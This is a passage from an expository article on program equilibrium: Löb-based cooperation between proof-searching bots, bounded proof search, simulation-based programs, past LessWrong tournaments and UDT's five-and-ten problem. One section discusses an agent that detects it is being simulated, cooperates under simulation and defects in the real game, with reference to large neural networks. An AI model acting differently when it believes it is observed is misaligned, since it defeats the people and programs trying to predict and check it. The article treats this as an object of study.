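5. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 4 and 3.
6. A and B. This follows from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate, and each search finds the proof it needs. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show that FairBot cooperates with itself.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines the argument for this case. Let φ be "both programs cooperate", and let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ is provable, then φ". Suppose that Ψ is provable. PA can then also prove that Ψ is provable, and the two results together give a proof of φ. A proof of φ makes both programs cooperate, which makes φ true. PA has therefore proved that if Ψ is provable, then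 φ. This conditional is Ψ, so PA has proved Ψ, and φ follows.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection had looked just as consistent. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof and otherwise defects, so only a prediction of cooperation can be self-fulfilling.

### Safety and tolerance

FairBot cannot be exploited if PA proves only true statements, because it cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Two FairBots are also in program equilibrium. A player who switches to another program can never get 3, because the remaining FairBot never cooperates with a defector, and mutual cooperation already gives each player 2. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows that this equilibrium holds for general Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs.

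The derivation's only assumptions about the two programs are lines 1 and 2. The programs can be in different programming languages, have different comments or encode proofs as numbers in different ways. They can even search in different formal systems, as long as the systems share enough theorems for the argument to work. Barasz and colleagues give an extreme example in which one FairBot searches in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, while the other searches in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. They still cooperate, but the FairBot with the false axiom is no longer safe. It would cooperate with a program that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, and that program defects.

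FairBot belongs to a class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about how its opponent acts against the agent itself and against certain simpler programs. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent treats two opponents alike whenever PA can prove that the two always behave alike. This meets the demand that a theory recognise differently written programs that behave alike, but only when PA can prove that they do. The paper also gives an algorithm that computes how any two modal agents will act against each other, although the agents themselves search through infinitely many proofs.

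### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and gets 2 when it could safely have had 3 by defecting, as an FDT agent would. PrudentBot corrects this with an additional test. It cooperates if and only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

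PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs it against opponents such as FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof of the false sentence "DefectBot cooperates", so a proof that FairBot defects has to show that PA does not prove that sentence. An inconsistent system proves everything, so this amounts to showing that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but PA+1 can prove it in one step. If PrudentBot ran both tests in PA, it could not establish that FairBot, or another PrudentBot, defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against both.

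Once PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot's remaining condition is the same as FairBot's, and the six lines above apply. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with itself and with FairBot. It also defects against CooperateBot and is unexploitable. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent must refer to a third program, as PrudentBot does, to cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with any modal agent that provably cooperates with FairBot, so an agent that checks only how its opponent treats it cannot distinguish them.

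PrudentBot's additional test checks how the opponent treats DefectBot, a program that always defects. This stands in for a counterfactual, whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot itself defected, and it can give the wrong answer. For example, a program that defects only when its opponent's text is exactly DefectBot's passes the test, so PrudentBot cooperates with it and gets 2, when defecting would have given PrudentBot 3.

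Other opponents penalise PrudentBot for defecting against DefectBot. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. No program avoids this kind of problem entirely, because for any two modal agents that behave differently against some modal opponent, another modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot may be good enough against the opponents one should expect to meet, since programs like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but they have not formalised that argument.

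### Searching with a budget

A search through all proofs never ends if there is no proof to find, so no computer could run FairBot as defined. A practical version searches only for proofs up to some length k. It is not obvious that two such programs still cooperate, because the proof they need might be longer than k, however large k is.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proved that two FairBots with budget k cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and suppose a formal system proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For two FairBots, p(k) says that they cooperate when their budget is k, and f(k) is k.

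The proof fits the budget because one general proof of fixed length covers all values of k. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the characters needed to write k, and their number grows only with the logarithm of k. A budget of a trillion, for instance, takes 40 binary digits to write. The function f must grow faster than a bound that depends on the logarithm of k and on how much longer a proof becomes when the system has to verify it internally.

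Critch extends the result to pairs of programs with different code and different budgets. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will, and must search further when the opponent's code is longer. If both budgets are above some threshold, the two cooperate. The theorem does not give the threshold, so a designer cannot use it to tell whether a particular budget is large enough. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding an explicit value for two FairBots as an open problem.

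### DupocBot and CupodBot

Critch and colleagues study FairBot with a budget under the name DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They compare it with its mirror image, CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection":

```
def DupocBot(k, opponent):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows that opponent cooperates: cooperate
    else: defect

def CupodBot(k, opponent):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows that opponent defects: defect
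    else: cooperate
```

CupodBot defects only after proving that its opponent defects, so it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. Opponents can still exploit it, depending on its proof budget. With a budget of 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

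For large k, two CupodBots defect against each other. This is surprising because each defects only if it proves that the other will, and neither seems to have any way to start. A proof that CupodBot defects against itself would make it defect, and the theorem that makes two DupocBots cooperate then implies that such a proof exists. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DupocBot would do against itself, roughly 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect.

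These results can hold even when the opponent's move is uncertain. Critch and colleagues define a randomised version of DupocBot that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. The probability that two copies with large budgets both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95.

They could not settle what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, but they conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They considered an argument from symmetry: swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two programs' actions should be opposite. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to be the one that defects. But the argument was not valid as it stood, because the swap does not change the proof checker inside each program. The symmetry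 would fail if proofs about cooperation were slightly shorter than the matching proofs about defection.

### Making the symmetry exact

Duclaux and colleagues removed this obstacle in 2026 by specifying a proof system called S. Earlier work had only listed the properties that a suitable system should have. S is PA with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one stands for 0 and the other for 1. The axiom does not specify which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

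Exchanging the two action symbols throughout a proof in S gives another valid proof of the same length, because the axioms of PA do not mention the actions and S includes its extra axiom in both orders. The exchange must also turn each program's name into the name of the mirror-image program. A sentence normally refers to a program by its code number, which contains no action symbols and would stay the same. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build each program's name from an expression that includes the action symbols.

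DupocBot and CupodBot are mirror images, so one's proof search succeeds exactly when the other's does, and they take opposite actions. DupocBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates while its opponent defects, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates. This holds for any budget k that the two programs share.

In this match, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, but neither program can prove the other's move within k symbols, so both searches fail. A CupodBot with a far larger budget than its opponent would avoid this loss. It could prove that DupocBot defects by going through every string of up to k symbols and confirming that none of them is the proof DupocBot is looking for.

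With the payoffs used so far, the three results give this table for large budgets:

| | Second is DupocBot | Second is CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| First is DupocBot | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
| First is CupodBot | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A designer choosing between these two programs would do better with DupocBot, the cautious one, whichever program the other designer chose. DupocBot also produces more cooperation, since two DupocBots cooperate with each other and two CupodBots do not.

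The theorem settles the question for S, whose design makes the symmetry exact. A system that treated the two actions differently would need a separate argument, though the outcome probably wouldn't depend on that difference.

### 159,000 lines of Lean

Duclaux and colleagues also wrote out S, the programs and the outcomes in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The result is about 159,000 lines long and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. To trust the results, a reader only has to check ten definitions, because Lean checks the rest.

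About 96,000 of those lines prove one fact that Critch and colleagues had assumed, that the formal system can verify its own proofs efficiently. The bounded version of Löb's theorem depends on this. Critch and colleagues took the work of verifying a proof to be proportional to the proof's length. For S, Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because the argument verifies only proofs whose length is some power of the logarithm of k, and the sixteenth power of such a length is less than k once k is large enough. Ignoring constants, the sixteenth power of log₂ k stays above k until k passes 3 × 10³². The true threshold for cooperation could be far smaller, but nobody has computed it.

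The work also overturned an example in the earlier paper. DIMCID is a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". For large k, it defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot. Critch and colleagues had posed the match with CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer, which seems right because CooperateBot never defects. But in formal logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would show that "I cooperate" is false, which would prove the conditional and make DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists.

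Schwarz's objection to FDT, that anything follows from a false supposition, applies here to a concrete program. DIMCID's rule was meant to express a counterfactual about what its opponent would do, but the statement it uses becomes trivially true once DIMCID can prove its own action. Expert reading did not catch this in a six-line program, which is a good reason to have a computer check such results.

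### Proving that a search will fail

Löb's theorem helps when a program has to prove that a search succeeds. Some matches require a proof that a search fails, and several of these remain open. Duclaux and colleagues analyse twelve programs, which form 78 pairings when each program is also paired with itself. They settle 69 of these pairings and leave nine open.

One open case is DupocBot against CupodTrollBot. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot's, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. DupocBot's text is different, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot must prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. It is easy to prove that DupocBot's text differs from CupodBot's, but CupodTrollBot acts on whether a proof exists, so DupocBot must also rule out a proof of the false claim that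 the texts are the same. It can do that only by showing that S has no contradiction of about k symbols, since a contradictory system can prove anything.

A failed search does not always have a proof of its failure within the same budget, as a simple program called AntiBot shows. AntiBot searches for a proof, within budget k, that AntiBot itself defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and S would have proved something false, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure within the same budget, there would be a proof within k that AntiBot defects, and the search would have succeeded.

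Con(n) is the statement that no proof of length up to n ends in a contradiction. For each n, S can prove Con(n) by checking finitely many strings, so the only question is how long the shortest proof is. Logicians had already studied this for other reasons. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a sceptic who accepts only claims about proofs of feasible size, and discusses whether a proof of Con(n) could persuade her that looking for a contradiction in PA is pointless.

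Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reviews the known bounds on the length of a proof of Con(n) in S. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that the length is at least n^ε for some ε above zero, and one type of proof system has a stronger lower bound of roughly n/(log n)². A polynomial length is always enough. The outcomes of the open matches depend on whether a proof of length about n exists, which Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded consistency problem. If DupocBot can prove within budget that CupodTrollBot's search fails, then S has a proof of Con(n) of about n symbols, for n close to k, and both programs cooperate and get 2. If it cannot, DupocBot defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates, and DupocBot gets 3, which is more than it would get by finding the proof.

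The same gap affects PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues define a version that runs both of its tests in S with budget k. It defects against CooperateBot, as intended, but it cooperates with DupocBot or with itself only if it can prove within k that the opponent's search fails against DefectBot. Using PA+1 solved this problem for the unlimited version, but the only remedy here is a larger budget.

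One natural repair would be to give the test about DefectBot a polynomially larger budget than the other test. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) notes that even a weak theory of arithmetic can prove that its polynomial-length proofs of Con(n) are correct for every n at once. Two such PrudentBots might therefore be able to show with a short proof that each other's longer search succeeds, although a full proof would still have to fit that step into the bounded Löb argument.

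That remedy would not work against every opponent. If the opponent searches for proofs in a stronger system than the program reading it, that program has to prove in its own system that the stronger one has no short contradiction. Pudlák thinks the length of such proofs grows faster than any polynomial when the program's system is weak enough by comparison, and notes that proving this would also prove P ≠ NP. So FairBot's tolerance for different formal systems when both programs look for proofs of success may not extend to proofs of failure.

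### How much of a decision theory this is

None of these programs contains a utility function. DupocBot would play the same way if the payoffs were 2 for mutual defection and 0 for mutual cooperation, and the symmetry argument works because the programs' code does not refer to payoffs. The designer has already chosen mutual cooperation as the goal, and the program only checks whether it can achieve that outcome safely. In a game with several good outcomes, or with a prize to divide, someone would first have to decide which outcome the program should try to prove. Barasz and colleagues point out that the natural analogues of FairBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems without solving them.

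Failed proof searches become a problem again when a program has a longer list of aims. Critch and colleagues add a third action to the Prisoner's Dilemma, more tempting and more harmful than defection. They ask for a program that aims for mutual cooperation, settles for mutual defection if it cannot prove mutual cooperation, and takes the third action only as a last resort. They leave open how to build such a program, because any proof of mutual defection has to take into account that the search for mutual cooperation has failed.

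Critch argues that these results challenge CDT. If two FairBots on separate computers print their answers at the same moment, a causal theorist might say that one of them should print "defect" and collect 3. Critch replies that no program can get 3 against FairBot, so no better outcome was available. Critch is right about which program to submit, but a CDT designer would agree. The dispute between CDT and FDT is about agents that weigh options when they run, which FairBot does not do, so Löb's theorem does not settle it.

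Search time is a more immediate obstacle. Critch and colleagues' sample code tries every string in order. With Python's 100 printable characters, a limit of 10 characters allows about 10²⁰ strings, and each additional character multiplies the number by 100. They note that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search, so a program that tried the right proof first would finish almost at once. They conjecture that two DupocBots with a well-guided search could cooperate on an ordinary computer. That seems plausible for programs that expect to face each other, now that AI agents can write proofs of this kind. It is less plausible for an unfamiliar opponent, where nobody knows in advance which proof to try. Duclaux and colleagues call running the search impractical and establish each outcome by proving what the programs would do. Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program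 may need degrees of confidence about what that program will do before any proof is available.

Every cooperation proof above starts from a line of code that specifies what the program does if its search succeeds, but the weights of a large trained network contain no such line. Critch and colleagues argue that their results need only a few general abilities, such as deriving beliefs from other beliefs and representing those derivations and the resources they require, and that highly general reasoners may well have them. But applying Löb's theorem also requires a proof that the particular reasoner will cooperate if it concludes that its opponent will. Nobody knows how to state that premise precisely for a large network, let alone prove it from the weights.

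## Programs that simulate each other

A program that cannot prove what its opponent will do may still be able to run the opponent and see. The simplest way is to run the opponent on the program's own code and copy the result:

```
def MirrorBot(opponent):
    return opponent(MirrorBot)
```

MirrorBot works when the other designer moves second. She reads it, sees that it will do whatever her program does, and submits a program that cooperates. But if both players submit MirrorBot, each run starts another and none returns an action. FairBot avoids this by searching for a proof of what the other program does instead of running it. Duclaux and colleagues count a completed simulation as such a proof, but they concentrate on proof search because simulations can recurse endlessly.

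### Cooperating without looking

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repaired the program by having it cooperate outright with some small probability ε:

```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

Suppose both players submit it. Every run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the probability that the chain contains at least n simulated runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This goes to zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability one. Summing (1 − ε)ⁿ over n ≥ 1 gives the average number of simulated runs, (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 when ε is 0.01. The last run in the chain cooperates without simulating its opponent, and each earlier run copies the move of the run it called, back to the real player. Both players therefore always cooperate, however small ε is.

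To see whether this is an equilibrium, take any opponent that cooperates with GroundedFairBot with probability p. The simulation runs the same program on the same input, so the simulated opponent also cooperates with probability p, and GroundedFairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the payoffs used so far, a player gains 3 when the other cooperates and loses 1 when it cooperates itself. The opponent therefore earns

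3[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 3ε + p(2 − 3ε).

If ε is below two thirds, the opponent's expected payoff rises with p and reaches its maximum of 2 when the opponent always cooperates. At exactly two thirds, the opponent gets 2 whatever it does, and above that it does better by defecting. Two GroundedFairBots are thus in program equilibrium for any ε above zero and up to two thirds. Their designers need not agree on ε, and one can set it to zero, since the other program will end every chain of simulations.

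An opponent that always defects earns 3ε and leaves GroundedFairBot with −ε. GroundedFairBot is therefore exploitable in the strict sense, though with ε at 0.01 it loses only a hundredth of a point. Halving ε halves this loss but roughly doubles the average length of the chain. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* counts the long run times as a weakness of the program. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld suggested that a clever compiler could avoid most of this work by detecting that two such programs were facing each other and returning "cooperate" at once, since they would only copy that answer back and forth.

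Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The probability ε of cooperating without simulating the opponent takes the place of the first round. Any strategy that reacts only to the opponent's last move can become a program for a one-shot game in the same way, and Oesterheld proves that the program inherits properties of the strategy, including how far an opponent can exploit it.

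### Whether to exploit a cooperator

Like FairBot, GroundedFairBot gives up a point by cooperating with CooperateBot. Oesterheld told Filan that this is not obviously a mistake, because the other designer might pick at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, and each later one cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the program before it. A program that defects against CooperateBot therefore loses the cooperation of the next program in the series. Oesterheld conceded that unconditional cooperators in real tournaments are mostly bad programs, which an entrant should exploit.

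To exploit them safely, a program has to know whether they would still cooperate if it defected, and simulation does not easily provide this logical counterfactual. Running the opponent against DefectBot has the same weakness as PrudentBot's test. Filan considered overwriting the place in memory where the simulated opponent stores its prediction, but he called this hacky and was not convinced that it was the right counterfactual. Oesterheld pointed out that the problem is easier if programs can run but not read each other, because a simulator can then replace every call to itself with the action it wants to test.

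### Simulators and provers

Two designers who both want robust cooperation may choose different methods. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld shows that GroundedFairBot and DupocBot cooperate with each other. Let G be the sentence "GroundedFairBot cooperates with DupocBot" and D the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with GroundedFairBot".

1. □G → D. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent does.
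2. D → G. GroundedFairBot either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot.
3. □G → G. This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. G. This follows from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

DupocBot finds this proof and cooperates, and GroundedFairBot copies that move. This assumes unlimited computation. GroundedFairBot usually has to run DupocBot's whole proof search to learn its move, so it needs enough computation for both simulation and proof search.

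PrudentBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but GroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The note therefore changes PrudentBot to look for a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If one designer sets θ to 0.99 and the other sets ε to 0.05, PrudentBot defects, so the designers still have to agree roughly on how much cooperation with DefectBot is acceptable.

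### Three players

With three players, the obvious extension is for each program to cooperate outright with probability ε and otherwise simulate both opponents. A run halts if it cooperates outright or if both of its simulations halt, so the probability h that it halts satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h². When ε is below one half, h is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε), which is about 1% when ε is 0.01. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs of this kind can fail to halt whenever each run starts more than one simulation on average.

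Cooper and colleagues show that simulating one randomly chosen opponent is enough to sustain cooperation in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which everyone punishes by defecting, if ε is at most one third. This method fails if the punishment has to target a particular player, because a simulation in which player 2 defects doesn't show whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

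One solution is to give all the programs the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and calls this count T. If T is zero, it acts without simulating any program. Otherwise it runs every program, including itself, on the list with the first number removed, then with the first two removed, and so on up to T. Each removal brings the simulated programs one step closer to the number below ε, where they all stop simulating, so no chain of simulations is deeper than T. In effect, the programs simulate a repeated game and then act on its history.

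The simulations still multiply at each level, and for small ε the average running time is infinite even though the programs halt with probability one. But with n players, only n simulations at each step are distinct, so a program that stores their results has an average running time that is finite and polynomial in 1/ε.

Cooper and colleagues recover a folk theorem by giving the programs shared random numbers. The programs can then sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minimax value. Feasible payoffs here include those that players reach by randomising together, for example by using one coin toss to decide who gets the larger share. The folk theorem for programs that compare texts covered only independent randomising.

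This approach requires more coordination. The exact match with a repeated game holds only if all the programs use the same ε and the same source of random numbers, though programs with different values of ε still halt. The programs also have to punish opponents that use private random numbers. No algorithm can always tell whether a program's output depends on such numbers, so the programs check whether the opponent accessed any, and could punish harmless use.

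### Without shared random numbers

If the programs don't share a source of random numbers, each has to supply its own to the programs it simulates. The simulations then show how the other programs might act, which may differ from how they will act.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the effect of shared random numbers with a game in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Any pirate can hire a lawyer, but one lawyer has no effect against a defector, while two enforce an equal split of 9 each. With shared random numbers, the two loyal pirates see the same defection and both hire lawyers, so full cooperation is an equilibrium.

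Now suppose the pirates have only private random numbers, and one of them switches to a program that defects with probability three quarters. The program can arrange its randomness so that each of the other two pirates detects the defection with probability at most three quarters, independently of each other and of what the program does in the real game. If the other two each hire a lawyer whenever they detect a defection, the deviating pirate averages 10.75. If they defect instead, it averages about 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10 it would get from full cooperation, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

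More elaborate simulations do not help the pirates. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs cannot sustain full cooperation in this game if they use each other only by running them and none deliberately runs forever. Every such program has a maximum simulation depth, which depends on its random numbers, and another program can detect a defection only if its own simulations go deeper. A pirate who defects only at great enough depths will escape detection often enough to profit. The full folk theorem therefore fails without shared randomness, and nobody yet knows exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain.

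Cooperation survives when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from every player's action, because the punishers then don't have to act together. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is such a game.

Repeated sampling can also help. In a trust game that Cooper and colleagues describe, player 1 has $3 and either keeps it or sends it to player 2. Sending doubles the money to $6, and player 2 then either keeps it all or returns $4. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money only if the simulation returns the $4. If player 2's program keeps everything with probability q, player 2 earns (1 − q)(2 + 4q) on average. Keeping everything a quarter of the time earns $2.25, more than the $2 from always returning the $4. If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return the $4, player 2 earns (1 −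 q)²(2 + 4q) on average, which is highest when q is zero. Player 2 then does best by submitting a program that always returns the $4. Such a program simulates nobody, so player 1's program can run it any number of times without starting a chain of simulations.

### The tournaments of 2013 and 2014

Programmers had tried simulation before Oesterheld published his program. In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the web forum LessWrong. Each entrant wrote a function in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, that received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return a move. Every program played every other program once. A program that ran out of time received the payoff for cooperating, and its opponent received the payoff for playing against a defector.

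*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, and the next two programs scored 38 and 36. All three ignored the opponent's code and moved at random, Sy's with a bias towards defecting. In the discussion that followed, entrants and readers attributed this to the difficulty of the task, since few people had much experience with Lisp and it was hard to write a program that ran its opponent and then responded sensibly. The entrants who tried hardest had prepared for other sophisticated programs but mostly faced simple ones.

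Luck accounts for part of the random programs' success, because a single round favoured programs with highly variable scores. Three functionally identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 28 and 26. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times, these cooperators each averaged about 26.1, and the three random programs fell to third, sixth and seventh place.

Analysing opponents did not do especially well in the reruns either. Quinn's program, which had the best average score, cooperated with CooperateBot and otherwise waited nine seconds before defecting. Any opponent that ran it twice would exceed the time limit and lose a point. The runner-up was meant to mirror opponents that simulated it properly, but it defected in every match of the original tournament. Several other entrants protected themselves by running a timer alongside each simulation and defecting if it took too long.

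The organiser of the second tournament, a forum member called tetronian2, built this protection into the rules. According to *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament*, matches now lasted 100 rounds, and programs written in Haskell could no longer read each other's code. They could run the opponent from any starting conditions, with five seconds for each round. A timing function returned either the opponent's answer or a notice that time had run out, so a simulation that never finished wasted only time. Programs could also avoid endless recursion by simulating the opponent against a different program or from a different history. The timing function itself needed debugging, because it caught every error signal and misbehaved when one timed simulation ran inside another.

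Eleven programs entered the tournament, which the organiser ran 1,000 times. In 963 runs, the same three programs reached the final and cooperated throughout. All three simulated the opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. The repeated game made this easy to test, because a program could give the simulation a hypothetical history that included the defection and see how the opponent responded. In a one-shot game between programs that read each other's code, answering the same question requires a logical counterfactual.

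### When simulation has a price

In the calculations so far, simulating another player did not lower the simulator's payoff. Kovařík and colleagues study games in which one player can give up some payoff to learn what the other will actually do. They compare this to a game in which one player decides whether to give up some payoff to let the other commit.

In the trust game above, charging player 1 for simulation changes how the players behave. Suppose player 1 can keep the $3, send it unchecked, or pay c to simulate player 2 and send the money only if player 2 will return $4. In an equilibrium where player 1 trusts player 2, player 2 can't return the $4 with probability 1. If it did, player 1 would save the fee and send the money unchecked, and player 2 would then do better to keep it.

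For any simulation cost c up to $0.75, there is an equilibrium in which player 2 is honest with probability 1 − c/3. Player 1 simulates two thirds of the time and sends the money without simulating the rest of the time. If a simulation costs $0.30, player 2 is honest 90% of the time, player 1 averages $3.60 and player 2 averages $2. Without simulation, player 1 gets $3 and player 2 gets nothing. Cheaper simulation makes player 2 more honest and player 1 better off. But there is still an equilibrium in which player 1 keeps the money and player 2 would have kept it if player 1 had sent it.

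A penalty for computation also upsets the equilibrium between two GroundedFairBots. CooperateBot earns the same 2 against GroundedFairBot without running any simulations, so if simulations reduce a designer's payoff at all, she does better to submit CooperateBot. The other designer then does better to submit DefectBot. The same is true of two DupocBots if proof search reduces payoffs. The gain from switching to CooperateBot is tiny when simulations take little computation, but it grows when a simulation means running a large model.

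### Telling a simulation from the real game

Simulation requires less of a program than proof does. Cooper and colleagues recommend it for opponents that are hard to interpret, such as large neural networks, because the simulator only has to run the network. The simulator does not need the weights if it can query the network on the right input. But two networks using GroundedFairBot's rule with an ε of 0.01 would need an average of 99 simulated runs for each decision, unless they could shorten the chain of simulations.

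The method also assumes that the simulated opponent cannot tell that it is in a simulation. An opponent that could tell would cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game. GroundedFairBot would then always cooperate, so the opponent would get 3 and GroundedFairBot would get −1. The definition of a program game rules this out, because a program receives the same kind of input in both cases. Real programs may find other clues, such as the time on a clock. For example, Quinn's program in 2013 tested whether its waiting instructions had been deleted, because Quinn had heard that rivals might delete them before running its code. No rival had done so, and the test had no effect.

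An agent that cannot tell whether it is being simulated has a reason to cooperate even if it follows CDT, as Neal argued for Newcomb's problem. The game runs the agent once for real, and GroundedFairBot simulates it with probability 1 − ε, so on average simulations make up a share (1 − ε)/(2 − ε) of its runs. Suppose the agent takes this share as its probability of being simulated and cares about what the real player receives. If it is in a simulation, cooperating causes GroundedFairBot to cooperate, and the real player gains 3. If it is in the real game, cooperating loses 1. The expected gain is positive exactly when ε is below two thirds, the same limit as in the designer's calculation.

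The agent loses this reason to cooperate once it can recognise the real game. A CDT agent then defects because it knows that its move can no longer affect GroundedFairBot's. An FDT agent also defects if the simulation ran its decision function on a recognisably different input, because its output in the real game then has no bearing on the simulation's result.

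## UDT as a search for proofs about one's own output

FairBot and GroundedFairBot have the aim of mutual cooperation written into their code. An agent that has only a utility function must instead work out what each of its possible outputs would lead to. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 as a rule for such agents, and Vladimir Slepnev turned it into a specific program a year later. Slepnev's agent needs only its own source code and the source code of its world, not a causal graph.

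Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, writes a decision problem as a program that calls the agent and returns the agent's utility. Here is Newcomb's problem, with 1 for taking one box and 2 for taking both:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0     # the prediction
    return box2 if agent() == 1 else box1 + box2     # the choice
```

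The agent looks for theorems about this program:

```
def agent():
    list every theorem "agent() == a implies world() == u"
        that has a proof of at most N characters
    return the a from the theorem with the highest u
```

Two such theorems follow from the text of `world()` alone: if the agent returns 1, the utility is 1,000,000, and if it returns 2, the utility is 1,000. The agent therefore returns 1 and receives 1,000,000.

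One of those two theorems has a false premise, since the agent returns only one of the two numbers. This does no harm, because the agent always returns the number in the premise of the best theorem on its list, in this case 1. That makes the premise true, so if the proof system proves only true statements, the agent gets the utility stated in the theorem.

FDT needed someone to decide beforehand which other programs depend on the agent's decision function, but here the proof search finds the dependence. Suppose the agent faces a twin whose source code differs from its own. If the proof system can show that the two programs always return the same move, it can also show that cooperating implies mutual cooperation and that defecting implies mutual defection, which has a lower payoff, so the agent cooperates. Against a program whose only instruction is "cooperate", the proof system can show that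 cooperating implies a payoff of 2 and defecting implies a payoff of 3, so the agent defects. Provable implication gives the right answer in both cases, whereas identical text was too strict a test of dependence for FDT and identical behaviour was too loose.

### The five-and-ten problem

The limit N is arbitrary because the decision problem does not determine how large it should be. The agent could do without N by stopping its search as soon as it has a theorem for each action, but it may then stop at a spurious proof, which is a valid proof of "if I do this, I get u" that depends on the agent not doing it.

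*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) derives the standard example. An agent can take $5 or $10 and keeps whatever it takes. For each action, it checks candidate utilities in a fixed order that Peano Arithmetic (PA) can verify, and records the first one it can prove. It starts with 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10. Let Five be the sentence "the agent takes $5" and Ten the sentence "the agent takes $10". As before, □ means "PA proves".

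1. □(Five → utility 5). This follows from the world's code.
2. □Five → □(not Ten). The agent takes only one of the two.
3. □(not Ten) → □(Ten → utility 0). A false premise implies anything.
4. □(Ten → utility 0) → Five. The agent records 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10, so it takes the $5.
5. □Five → Five. This follows from lines 2 to 4.
6. Five. This follows from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

The agent takes the $5. There is no mistake in the logic, since "if I take $10, I get $0" is true of an agent that doesn't take $10, and the agent leaves the $10 because it has proved that sentence. The argument can fail at line 4, which requires PA to prove that the agent will reach the spurious claim before the correct one. Otherwise PA could not infer from the existence of a proof that the agent acts on it.

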